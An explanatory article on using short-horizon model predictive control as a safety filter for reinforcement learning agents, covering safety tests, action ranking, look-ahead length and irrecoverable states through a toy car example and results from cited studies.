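# Model predictive control with a short look-ahead as a safety filter for reinforcement learning agents

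## Agents, predictors and planning a few steps ahead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes before it is carried out and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. To check an action, some filters use a learned model to predict where it will lead over the next few steps. This method comes from model predictive control, which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s.

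### Learning by trial and error

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state. For a car, the state might include its position, its speed and the position of a pedestrian ahead. The actions might be to accelerate, brake or coast, and the reward might be the distance covered. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to propose an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network.

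Training aims at a high total of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The action value gives the total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

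$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Many algorithms estimate $Q$ from experience and then favour the action with the highest estimate. If the agent has never tried an action in a given kind of state, the estimate is a guess, and the agent has to try the action to improve it. Agents therefore commonly pick actions at random a fixed fraction of the time. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace many harmful actions to this exploration, and add that an agent that has stopped exploring is still not guaranteed to be safe. Its estimates may be wrong in states that it rarely visited. Even accurate estimates may favour a risky action because the reward outweighs the expected damage.

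Engineers usually have a fair idea of which outcomes to forbid, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road. Model-free methods learn without a model of the environment, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) points out that they typically have no way to use that knowledge. The agent therefore has to commit some violations before it learns to avoid them. With a predictor, which is a learned model of what an action will lead to, the agent can make such mistakes in simulation first.

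### Model predictive control

Researchers use learned models in two rather different ways. The model can generate extra practice data for training the policy, or it can help choose the next action while the agent is running. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe planning at decision time as an instance of model predictive control, which works as a loop:

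1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the predictor to work out where different sequences of $H$ actions would lead.
3. Choose the best sequence that breaks no rule.
4. Execute its first action only, discard the rest, and start again from the new state.

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in each plan, counting the action about to be executed as the first. Control engineers often write $N$ instead. They also call the method receding horizon control, because the window of $H$ steps moves forward with the system. The controller executes only the first action of each plan, discards the rest, and plans again from the measured state instead of the predicted one, so an error in the last prediction does not carry over into the next plan.

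Written as a mathematical problem, with $\hat{T}$ for the predictor and hats on everything predicted, the choice at time $t$ is

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \ \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{i}\, r(\hat{s}_i, a_i)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat{s}_0 = s_t,\qquad \hat{s}_{i+1} = \hat{T}(\hat{s}_i, a_i),\qquad \hat{s}_{i+1} \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for } i = 0,\dots,H-1.$$

The top line is the predicted reward. The conditions below it require the plan to start from the present state, follow the predictor from one step to the next, and stay out of $S_{\text{unsafe}}$, the set of states the designer declared off limits. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. The formula places no condition on step $H+1$, so a plan that satisfies it could end one step short of a wall. Control engineers commonly deal with this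 by requiring the plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe forever.

Model predictive control appealed to the process industries largely because it can account for limits on a system's operation. A plant must keep temperatures, pressures and flows within bounds while running as profitably as it can. Many of these processes also change slowly, which leaves time to solve an optimisation problem before the next valve setting is due, whereas controlling a robot or a car leaves much less time.

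One of two common ways to solve the problem is numerical optimisation, which treats the $H$ actions as unknowns and adjusts them together until no further improvement is possible. If the predicted state is a linear function of the previous state and action, the rules are linear limits, and the cost is quadratic, then the problem is a quadratic program, which fast standard solvers can handle. With a neural network as the predictor, the problem is in general nonconvex, so a solver may return a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, or fail to find an acceptable plan even though one exists. Starting from the previous plan, shifted by one step, saves a lot of computation.

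The alternative is to sample action sequences. The planner draws a batch, runs each sequence through the predictor, discards those that pass through an unsafe state and scores the others by predicted reward. Many versions then draw a second batch close to the best of the first. Sampling only requires the predictor to run forwards, which suits neural networks. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), for example, the planner evaluates 8 or 16 candidate sequences at a time, over horizons of half a second, one second or two seconds. The robot executes only the opening steps of the chosen sequence before planning again.

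Sixteen sequences are a small sample. A car with three possible actions at each step has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences over a horizon of 10 steps, and about 3.5 billion over 20 steps. A planner that samples therefore relies on good sequences being common, or on something, such as the agent's own policy, to guide it towards them.

### What a safety filter is

So far the planner has chosen every action, for reward as well as safety. A safety filter only checks whether each action the agent proposes may go ahead, and the agent keeps its own policy, which its designers can train however they like. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides such a filter into a backup policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action if it does not.

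In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) built the whole safety filter from model predictive control. The filter searches for a safe plan that begins with the agent's proposed action, or with the closest action that allows a safe plan. They argue that the filter has an easier problem than the agent, since it must keep the system safe but need not perform the task well. The source of the proposals makes little difference to how the filter works, and they suggest that it could also supervise a student driver.

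According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, a practical filter must decide before the control deadline, use a state estimate recent enough to trust, offer a feasible alternative action, and have a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

Könighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods into those that reshape the reward, those that add a separate cost with a limit on it, and those that block actions at run time. Safety filters belong to the third group but are easy to confuse with the other two.

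When safety enters the reward only as a penalty, an agent may accept some risk in exchange for a higher reward. Suppose that a fast route earns 10 and a slow route 4, that a crash earns −50, and that the fast route ends in a crash one time in twenty. The fast route is then worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 50 = 7$ on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it and crashes on 5% of its trips. The designer can raise the penalty. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large it must be, in an environment without randomness, for every safe action to have a higher value than every unsafe one. That ranking holds for the exact values, but an agent still in training has only estimates. In their experiments with simulated walking and running robots, combining the penalty with a learned model led to far fewer violations than several model-free methods did. The penalty changes what the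 agent learns, but no separate component checks the actions it chooses.

A limit on average harm keeps reward and safety apart. The designer defines a cost $c(s,a)$ that measures violations and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

for some budget $d$. Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process. If $c$ counts crashes and $d$ is 0.05 per trip, the agent that crashes on one trip in twenty is within its budget. For some kinds of harm, such as wear on a machine, an average is what the designer cares about. For a collision with a pedestrian it is a weak promise. Wabersich and Zeilinger set a stricter standard, a minimum probability that the system stays within its limits at every time step, taken together. The words "taken together" carry a lot of weight here: a system that is safe with probability 99.9% at each step, independently,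 has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation.

Looking ahead with a predictor is one of several ways to build the monitor. The other main approaches differ in what the designer must supply.

- Control barrier functions need a function that is non-negative exactly on a set of safe states, together with assurance that some available action can always stop it from falling below zero.
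- Reachability analysis needs a model of the dynamics and enough computation to work backwards from the unsafe states and find every state from which the system can stay safe.
- Logic-based shields need a finite model of the environment and a formal statement of the safety rule, from which an algorithm computes which actions to allow in each state.

Barrier functions, reachability analysis and shields all require difficult work in advance. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a valid barrier function is generally hard to construct for a nonlinear system, and the computation needed for reachability analysis on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields have been used in environments with billions of states, but they expect real applications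 to demand far more. A predictive filter looks for one safe plan from the system's current state, so it never has to map out the safe states, but it must repeat the search at every step.

### The case for a short look-ahead

Looking one step ahead is not enough, because an action can break no rule when the agent takes it and still make a later disaster unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a pedestrian, has not hit anyone yet. But with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, and a filter has to intervene before the car reaches it.

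In the same example, Thomas and colleagues observe that a car which can only speed up or slow down never has to plan further ahead than the time it takes to stop completely. They start from the assumption that, in practice, predictions over relatively few steps are enough to avoid violations. The car illustrates this assumption, but it would have to be checked separately for any other system.

Put in general form, the argument says that a short look-ahead suffices on three premises:

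1. Harm follows soon after it becomes unavoidable.
2. The predictor is accurate over that span.
3. The filter finds a safe action whenever one exists.

Suppose the car is in a state from which it can still avoid every collision. Then at least one action leads to another such state. Any action that gives up the last chance of escape leads to a collision within the span, whatever the car does next. A look-ahead that covers the span therefore finds a collision on every continuation, and the filter rejects the action. Because the predictor is accurate, this result holds on the road as well as in the model. The search finds one of the remaining actions, and taking it puts the car in another state from which it can avoid every collision. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a look-ahead of fixed length protects the car indefinitely if it starts in a safe state.

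Each premise can fail. A delivery robot that has driven too far to get home on its battery may keep working normally for another hour. A learned predictor is least reliable where its training data are thin. When a planner looks several steps ahead, it feeds the predictor's output back into it, so the errors build up. A planner that samples 16 of 59,049 sequences may also miss the only one that brakes in time.

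A longer horizon can catch harm that arrives later. Thomas and colleagues note that a designer who does not know the necessary length could choose a generous one, but errors then have more room to compound. Each added step also multiplies the number of sequences to search. The argument therefore holds only if some horizon is long enough to include the harm and short enough for the predictor and the search to handle. The car stops in two and a half seconds, or 25 steps at ten decisions per second, and a predictor may well be accurate enough over that many steps. For the robot with the failing battery, the same rate of decisions would mean 36,000 steps.

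## How the filter rejects actions and picks among the rest

At every step, a look-ahead filter goes through the same procedure:

1. Measure the current state and obtain the agent's proposed action.
2. Draw up a list of candidate actions, including the proposal. With only a few possible actions, list them all. With many, sample some.
3. For each candidate, use the predictor to work out what could happen over the $H$ steps that begin with it.
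4. Reject the candidates whose predictions fail a safety test.
5. Rank the rest and execute the best one.
6. Observe the new state and start again.

Prediction takes most of the computation, so some filters check the agent's proposal first and consider alternatives only if it fails. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) describes a filter like this for simulated robot arms. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its output is partly random, so the filter can draw several candidates from it, each a half-second sequence of ten movements. The filter simulates one candidate and, if that breaks a rule, 15 more. Since the first candidate usually passed, the filter simulated fewer than two per decision on average.

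The designer must decide when a prediction counts as safe and which safe action is best. Researchers have made both choices in several ways, often using the same terms for different things.

### What "safe for H steps" can mean

Suppose a toy car drives along a row of cells towards a wall at a speed of 0 to 4 cells per step. Each action changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and the car then moves at the new speed. It crashes if the new speed exceeds the number of free cells ahead. The car is travelling at speed 3 with 9 free cells ahead, and the filter looks $H = 4$ steps ahead.

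An every-path test accepts an action only if all continuations are safe, whatever the agent does next. For a one-path test, a single safe continuation is enough. An own-policy test assumes that the agent will carry on with its own policy and checks where that leads. Take an agent that always holds its speed after the present step. The distances over four steps are then:

| Action now | Longest possible | Shortest possible | If the agent then holds its speed |
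|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to 2 | 2+3+4+4 = 13 | 2+1+0+0 = 3 | 2+2+2+2 = 8 |
| Hold 3 | 3+4+4+4 = 15 | 3+2+1+0 = 6 | 3+3+3+3 = 12 |
| Accelerate to 4 | 4+4+4+4 = 16 | 4+3+2+1 = 10 | 4+4+4+4 = 16 |

With 9 free cells, the every-path test rejects all three actions (braking, holding and accelerating). The one-path test rejects only accelerating, and the own-policy test allows only braking.

The every-path test is far too strict here, since the car could stop within 3 cells. It would not let a parked car with 9 free cells set off, because a car that speeds up at every step would cover 1+2+3+4 = 10 cells. Researchers call the rejection of safe actions conservatism. The test is so conservative because it ignores that the filter will check the agent again at the next step and can prevent the reckless continuations then. Checking every path makes more sense for things the filter does not control.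 If a pedestrian ahead might step either way, the filter needs a plan that works in both cases.

The case for a short look-ahead relies on the one-path test, which rejects an action only when no continuation avoids harm. But a safe continuation protects the car only if the car follows it, so the filter must be ready to override the agent at later steps. Descriptions of actual systems do not always make clear which test the system uses. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) introduces its shield as picking actions whose continuations are all safe, but its formal definition requires only one safe continuation.

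Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the own-policy test and attach a probability to it. The agent with policy $\pi$ may continue as long as

$$\Pr\left(s_0,\dots,s_H \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid \pi\right) \ge 1-\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the risk that the designer will tolerate. Their filter estimates this probability by running the policy many times in a learned model. If the toy car's agent chose each of its three actions with equal probability, 24 of the 81 possible sequences would keep it within the 9 cells. Its chance of staying safe would be about 30%, and it would fail the test for any sensible $\Delta$. For an estimate that is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$, Goodall and Belardinelli show that an exact model would need

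$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated runs. That is 185 runs for an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

The result of an own-policy test depends more on the policy than on the proposed action. At speed 3, the agent that always holds its speed fails, but an agent that holds its speed once and then brakes would cover only 6 cells and pass, although both propose the same action now. A failed test also doesn't show which other action would be safe. When the test fails in Goodall and Belardinelli's system, a backup policy trained for safety takes over.

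When an agent's policy is deterministic, the path it follows is one of the possible continuations. An action that passes the every-path test therefore also passes the own-policy test, and any action that passes the own-policy test also passes the one-path test.

Sampling causes opposite errors in the one-path and every-path tests. After holding its speed, the toy car has 27 possible continuations, of which 6 are safe. A filter that samples five of them at random will miss all the safe ones about 28% of the time, and the one-path test will then reject an acceptable action. If the model is accurate, this is the only error the one-path test can make, because any safe continuation the filter finds really exists. The every-path test instead lets a dangerous action through when the filter happens not to sample the crash.

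### Which safe action is best

The easiest way to rank the remaining actions is by the agent's own scores. If the agent estimates an action value $Q$ for each action, the filter executes the highest-valued action it has not rejected, as Giacobbe and Kroening's shield does. This adds almost no computation. However, $Q$ is estimated as if the agent will follow its own policy afterward, and the filter may prevent that.

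A filter can instead change the proposal as little as possible. Wabersich and Zeilinger do this by solving the following problem, shown here without the margins they add for prediction errors:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \ \lVert a_0 - a^{\text{prop}} \rVert_2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat{s}_0 = s_t,\quad \hat{s}_{i+1}=\hat{T}(\hat{s}_i,a_i),\quad \hat{s}_i \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{ for } i=0,\dots,H-1,\quad \hat{s}_H \in S_{\text{term}}.$$

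Here $a^{\text{prop}}$ is the agent's proposal and $S_{\text{term}}$ is the terminal set. If the proposal allows a safe plan, the minimum is zero and the filter changes nothing. Only the plan's first action appears in the top line. The other actions only show that a safe continuation exists, and the formula doesn't require them to be useful. If an action combines steering and braking, for example, the designer also has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as a given amount of braking.

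The third option is to choose the first action of the safe plan with the highest predicted reward. The filter then acts as an ordinary model predictive controller for that step, and the agent's proposal does not affect the choice.

These rankings can disagree. Suppose the agent in the toy car scores accelerating at 8, braking at 6 and holding its speed at 5. The agent proposes accelerating, but the one-path test rejects it. A filter that goes by the agent's scores would then brake. A filter that makes the smallest change would hold the speed, since 0 is closer than −1 to the proposed +1. If the reward is the distance covered over four steps, braking and holding tie, because the car can follow either with moves that use up all 9 cells.

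*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) names three ways of correcting an action. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement swaps a rejected action for a safe one, and projection swaps it for the closest safe one. Masking requires the filter to find all the safe actions, while the other two require it to find only one, which often takes less computation.

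Jin and colleagues point out that most replacement schemes use a fixed fallback action or a random safe one, without considering its effect on the task. To test this, they trained an agent on a small grid and then placed obstacles across the route it had learned. A shield that replaced each unsafe action with "stop" kept the agent safe but left it standing in front of the obstacles indefinitely. Their own shield simulates the next few moves with the safety check on, updates a temporary copy of the agent's action values, and chooses by the updated values. With a prediction horizon of zero, which by their count covers only the immediate move, the agent went round in a loop. With a horizon of one, it found the new shortest route to the goal. In a second grid, where a gate stayed shut until the third time step, the "stop" shield did slightly better than theirs because the agent waited at the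 gate and went through as soon as it opened. If the gate had stayed shut longer, a detour would have been quicker.

### When staying close to the proposal goes wrong

If an agent proposes to drive through a wall, the closest safe behaviour may be to drive up to the wall and stay there. This is a particular problem for policies that have several distinct options in mind, because a filter that sees only the favourite option cannot switch to another. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, studied it with a simulated car that could park in any of four places. They trained a separate policy for each place and combined them into one policy that proposes four routes. A weight on each route favours places that are nearby and in the direction the car is facing. They compared four configurations:

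- No filter: the car follows the combined policy.
- Single-route filter: the car stays as close as it safely can to the route with the highest weight.
- Parallel filter: the filter corrects each of the four routes separately, then chooses the one with the highest predicted return over the horizon.
- Mixture filter: the filter looks for the safe route that is most likely under the four proposals taken together.

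The mixture filter minimises

$$-\log \sum_{m=1}^{4} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(\hat{s}_{0:H};\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

subject to the safety rules. In this formula $\hat{s}_{0:H}$ is the planned route, $\alpha_m$ is the weight of proposal $m$, $\mu_m$ is the proposed route itself, and $\Sigma_m$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the car departs from it. A plan that is far from one proposal can still score well if it is near another. The filter can therefore move the car to a different route without any explicit rule for switching.

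Jun and Joa ran 50 scenarios in which a wall blocked the routes with the highest weights, and 50 in which those routes were open. Success meant reaching any of the four places within 50 seconds without a collision. One step lasts a tenth of a second, so the two horizons are one second and two seconds:

| Favourite routes | Horizon | Single-route | Parallel | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 steps | 0/50 | 0/50 | 48/50 |
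| Blocked | 20 steps | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Open | 10 steps | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Open | 20 steps | 50/50 | 17/50 | 49/50 |

No car with a filter collided with anything. The cars that failed stayed safe but never arrived. Jun and Joa give no success count for the unfiltered policy, but it crashed in both episodes they illustrate.

The single-route filter failed every time the wall was there, because the route it was trying to stay close to was a dead end. In the open layout, it failed with the shorter horizon but succeeded in all 50 scenarios with the longer one. The parallel filter did surprisingly badly, even though it had all four routes to choose from and ranked them by predicted return. Jun and Joa attribute this to adding up the return over only a second or two, which misses the longer-term consequences that the original policies had learned to take into account. Ranking by return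 therefore does not necessarily fix the problem with ranking by closeness. The mixture filter also ranks by closeness, in a sense, but to the whole set of proposals.

The mixture filter was also faster, since it solves one optimisation problem per step while the parallel filter solves four. With the 20-step horizon, the mixture filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the 100 milliseconds available, while the parallel filter took 237 milliseconds in one layout and 351 in the other.

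Jun and Joa also prove a limit on how much return a filter can cost. The expected discounted return falls by no more than

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2D},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that one action can change the expected return, compared with following the policy, and $D$ limits how far the choices of the original and the filtered policy can differ in any state, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This gives some support to the idea of making small changes, but the limit is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it comes to about $14{,}000\,\epsilon\sqrt{D}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the whole return cannot exceed 100. With $\epsilon = 1$, the formula then rules nothing out unless $D$ is below about 0.00005.

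### Telling safe candidates from unsafe ones

Jun and Joa's filter plans with the same equations that the simulator uses to move the car, so it can compare routes exactly. The comparison is much harder with a learned predictor, as Bolla's experiments with robot arms show.

Bolla first gave the filter an exact copy of the simulator as its predictor. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the arm knocked an object it was not supposed to move or pressed on something too hard. If every candidate broke a rule, the filter could also try two fixed movements. On one set of household tasks, the share of episodes that were safe rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task completion fell from 88% to 83%.

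Bolla then trained six safety critics, networks that estimate the chance of a violation without simulating the steps. Each critic's score is the probability that it rates an unsafe case as more dangerous than a safe one, with 0.5 being chance. Over all decisions pooled, the critics that were given the candidate action scored between 0.778 and 0.864, but a critic given only the state also scored 0.864. The critics had mostly learned to recognise dangerous situations. When they compared the 16 candidates available at a single moment, their scores fell to between 0.551 and 0.560.

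A filter has to recognise danger and also choose a safer action, and a predictor that is good enough for the first job can still be nearly useless for the second. At decisions where the first candidate was unsafe and at least one other was safe, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. The critics had little to learn from, though, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in their training data included both safe and unsafe candidates, and all came from one policy.

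Choosing well among the policy's own candidates may also matter less than expected. Bolla ran a version that skipped the ranking and tried only the two fixed movements, which lift the arm straight up or away from the nearest object. This version came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's safety on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on the other. It still needed the exact simulator to compare those movements with the original candidate.

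### An early learned system with human vetoes

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a learned predictor with a learned veto to keep an agent safe during training without constant human supervision. For the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, a person watched the agent through a web page and blocked unsafe actions, which forced the agent to choose again. Prakash and colleagues used these decisions to train a "blocker" network, which imitates the person's vetoes and takes over for the rest of training.

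Meanwhile, another network trained on 50 episodes of random exploration to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. For the next 150 episodes, a planner sampled random action sequences and used the network's reward predictions to choose the agent's actions. A policy without a planner then learned from the episodes that reached the goal and trained for 1,000 more episodes with the blocker still in place.

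Prakash and colleagues tried this hybrid system in two small worlds. GridWorld is a 4×4 grid with squares that are on fire. In Island Navigation, the agent sees the world as a 32×32 image and has to avoid the water. For comparison they trained an ordinary policy gradient agent, which learns by making well-rewarded actions more likely and uses no predictor. Over 1,200 episodes, the agents entered catastrophic states this many times:

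| Agent | GridWorld | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient, with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

When both agents had a blocker, the hybrid agent had 7 catastrophes in GridWorld, compared with 54 for the ordinary agent, and 22 in Island Navigation, compared with 157. Much of this difference does not come from vetoes, because in both worlds the hybrid agent without a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the ordinary agent with one. Prakash and colleagues attribute this partly to faster learning, because an agent that masters the task sooner spends less time moving into fire.

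The hybrid agent also had a better blocker, because the planner produced more varied data for it to learn from. Prakash and colleagues measured this in Island Navigation on decisions that they had kept out of training. Precision is the share of vetoes that were justified, and recall is the share of unsafe actions that the blocker vetoed:

| Steps of human supervision | Precision, hybrid | Recall, hybrid | Precision, model-free | Recall, model-free |
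|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.4% | 100% | 53% | 98% |
| 750 | 80% | 92% | 52% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 100% | 70% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |

Prakash and colleagues write that the hybrid system's blocker had the higher recall on average, but they report 98% for it and 98.5% for the other blocker. Its advantage is in precision. After 1,000 steps, about one in five of its vetoes was unnecessary, compared with three in ten for the other blocker. The catastrophe counts come from blockers with 1,000 steps of training, which Prakash and colleagues chose so that the blockers would be imperfect. The hybrid blocker had nevertheless caught every unsafe action in the test data. The agent ended up in the water 22 times anyway, so the test data evidently did not cover all the situations it got into.

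In this system, the planner looks several steps ahead for reward, but the veto judges one action at a time. This is enough in a grid where the agent moves one square per step and can always turn away from the water at the last moment, but it would not be enough for the toy car. At speed 3 with 3 free cells, holding the speed causes no crash on this step, so a blocker that only recognises crashes would allow it. The car would then be at the wall and would crash on the next step, because it could not slow below speed 2. A person who thinks ahead could veto the action in time, and a blocker might learn to do the same, but the system would then depend on the person's foresight.

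In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the look-ahead to decide when to veto an action. Their filter runs the agent's current policy forward in four learned models of the environment, and a blocker estimates the danger at each predicted step. If the estimate passes a threshold at any step, a planner takes over and searches for a sequence of actions that combines high predicted reward with distance from danger. They tested the filter on a puck that has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck can stop in a single step in the first version of the task, but needs 13 steps to stop from full speed in the second. A veto on single actions worked in the first version and failed in the second, whereas their filter prevented almost all catastrophes in both. Their system also differed in how it explored and how it penalised danger during training, so the look-ahead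 may not account for the whole improvement.

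## How far ahead the filter has to look

Suppose the filter's predictions are perfect and its search always finds a safe sequence if one exists. The horizon can then fail only by being too short. The toy car is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how many steps the filter needs.

### The toy car at four horizons

The car is again travelling at speed 3 with 9 free cells ahead, and the filter applies the one-path test, which accepts an action if at least one continuation is safe. If the car accelerates to speed 4, it covers the least ground by braking at every later step. The last column of the table counts the doomed situations the filter would let the car enter. These are combinations of speed and free cells in which the car has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

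| Horizon | Shortest distance if the car accelerates now | Result with 9 free cells | Doomed situations the filter lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H=1$ | 4 | accepted | 10 |
| $H=2$ | 4+3 = 7 | accepted | 4 |
| $H=3$ | 4+3+2 = 9 | accepted | 1 |
| $H=4$ | 4+3+2+1 = 10 | rejected | 0 |

With $H=3$, the filter allows the car to accelerate. The car moves 4 cells, which leaves it at speed 4 with 5 free cells. Stopping now takes at least 3+2+1 = 6 cells, so the filter rejects every action, and the car crashes within three moves whichever actions it takes.

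Speed 4 with 5 free cells is the only situation that a three-step look-ahead allows even though a crash is unavoidable. A designer could therefore test this filter on many runs without seeing a crash, because the car never reached that combination.

For the one-path test, $H=4$ closes the last gap, and a longer horizon would change nothing, because braking adds no distance after the fourth move. The every-path test becomes stricter as the horizon grows. At $H=3$ it would still let the parked car with 9 free cells set off, since the longest continuation covers only 6 cells, but at $H=4$ it would block that move. The own-policy test follows the agent's own choices, so an agent that always holds its speed fails at any speed above zero once the horizon is long enough.

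### Irrecoverable states and H*

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to an unsafe state. The designer only has to specify the unsafe states. Which other states are irrecoverable depends on how the system moves, and the designer may not know that in advance. For the toy car it is easy to calculate. Full braking from speed $v$ covers

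$$(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells, so the car is in an irrecoverable state whenever it has fewer free cells than that.

Their central assumption is that there is some number $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of $H^*$ actions passes through an unsafe state. The smallest such number matters for a filter. For the toy car it is 3, the most moves the car can make from speed 4 with 5 free cells, counting the one that ends in the crash.

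The filter needs a horizon of $H = H^*+1$ steps. The first step is the action under test, which may take the system into an irrecoverable state, and the harm may then take another $H^*$ steps to occur. For the toy car, $H^* = v_{\max}-1$, where $v_{\max}$ is its top speed. If the top speed were 10, the filter would need a horizon of 10 steps, although the car would need 45 cells to stop. The necessary horizon grows linearly with top speed, even though the stopping distance from that speed grows quadratically.

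Robotics researchers had the same idea much earlier. In *Inevitable collision states* (2004), Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which the system eventually collides with a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. This is an irrecoverable state in which the harm is a collision. The definition includes no time limit, so it does not guarantee that an $H^*$ exists.

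In *Viability Theory*, Aubin (1991) studies systems that have to stay within a set of constraints. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can satisfy the constraints forever. The irrecoverable states are those that satisfy the constraints now but lie outside the kernel. Aubin also defines a larger set, the exit tube, which contains the states from which at least one solution satisfies the constraints for a prescribed length of time.

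A look-ahead filter with the one-path test in effect checks whether the proposed action leads into an exit tube. Each extra step of look-ahead removes some irrecoverable states from the tube, so the last column of the table falls from 10 to 4, 1 and 0. $H^*$ is the look-ahead length at which the tube has shrunk to the kernel. If the tube keeps shrinking however long the horizon is, no finite look-ahead is enough.

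A state is in the viability kernel if at least one future from it is safe. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) also describes the invariance kernel, the set of states from which every future is safe. One reason to study it is that some systems face disturbances that nobody controls. The every-path test checks whether every future from a state is safe for $H$ steps.

### When no fixed horizon is long enough

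A car among fixed obstacles needs to look no further ahead than the time it takes to stop. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the stopping distance of a vehicle at speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$ as $v^2/2a$, and the stopping time as $v/a$. For the car in the earlier example, with $v=20$ and $a=8$, the stopping time is 2.5 seconds.

If the obstacle is coming towards the car at speed $v_b$, stopping is not enough. The car also has to reverse until it is moving away as fast as the obstacle approaches. Fraichard shows that it then needs a gap of

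$$\frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a}.$$

For an obstacle approaching at 10 metres per second, the gap is about 56 metres, and the manoeuvre takes 3.75 seconds if the car can accelerate backwards as hard as it brakes. A 2.5-second horizon would be too short for the filter, but 4 seconds would be long enough.

Now suppose the car is in a long single-lane tunnel and can reverse at only 5 metres per second, while a truck approaches at 10 and will not stop. The gap closes by at least 5 metres every second, so a truck 500 metres away reaches the car within about 100 seconds, and a truck 5 kilometres away within about 1,000 seconds. If the tunnel is long enough, the car cannot escape in either case. Whatever horizon the designer picks, a truck could be far enough away that the collision falls beyond it and the filter does not detect it.

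Fraichard concludes that a robot among moving objects should in general reason over an infinite horizon, or at least until it reaches a goal where it is safe. He also reviews the collision avoidance methods of several robots that had worked among crowds. One, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station, predicted the motion of people nearby but allowed movements that would lead to a collision after a set time limit. None of the robots had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures, admitting that this is provocative, that the people around them avoided the robots. He doesn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a lack of collisions as proof that a robot's horizon is long enough.

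Long delays can also occur without moving obstacles. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a small plane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The plane cannot stop in the air, and it may be bound to hit a wall eventually, even if it can fly on for some time. If so, every state inside the cave is irrecoverable, and so is every state outside it from which the plane cannot avoid entering. The horizon the filter needs depends on how long the plane can keep flying before it hits something.

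A car that cannot reverse can still stop in a dead-end alley and stay there safely, so LaValle does not count this as an inevitable collision. A filter that checks only for collisions would let the car drive in, even if it could never leave.

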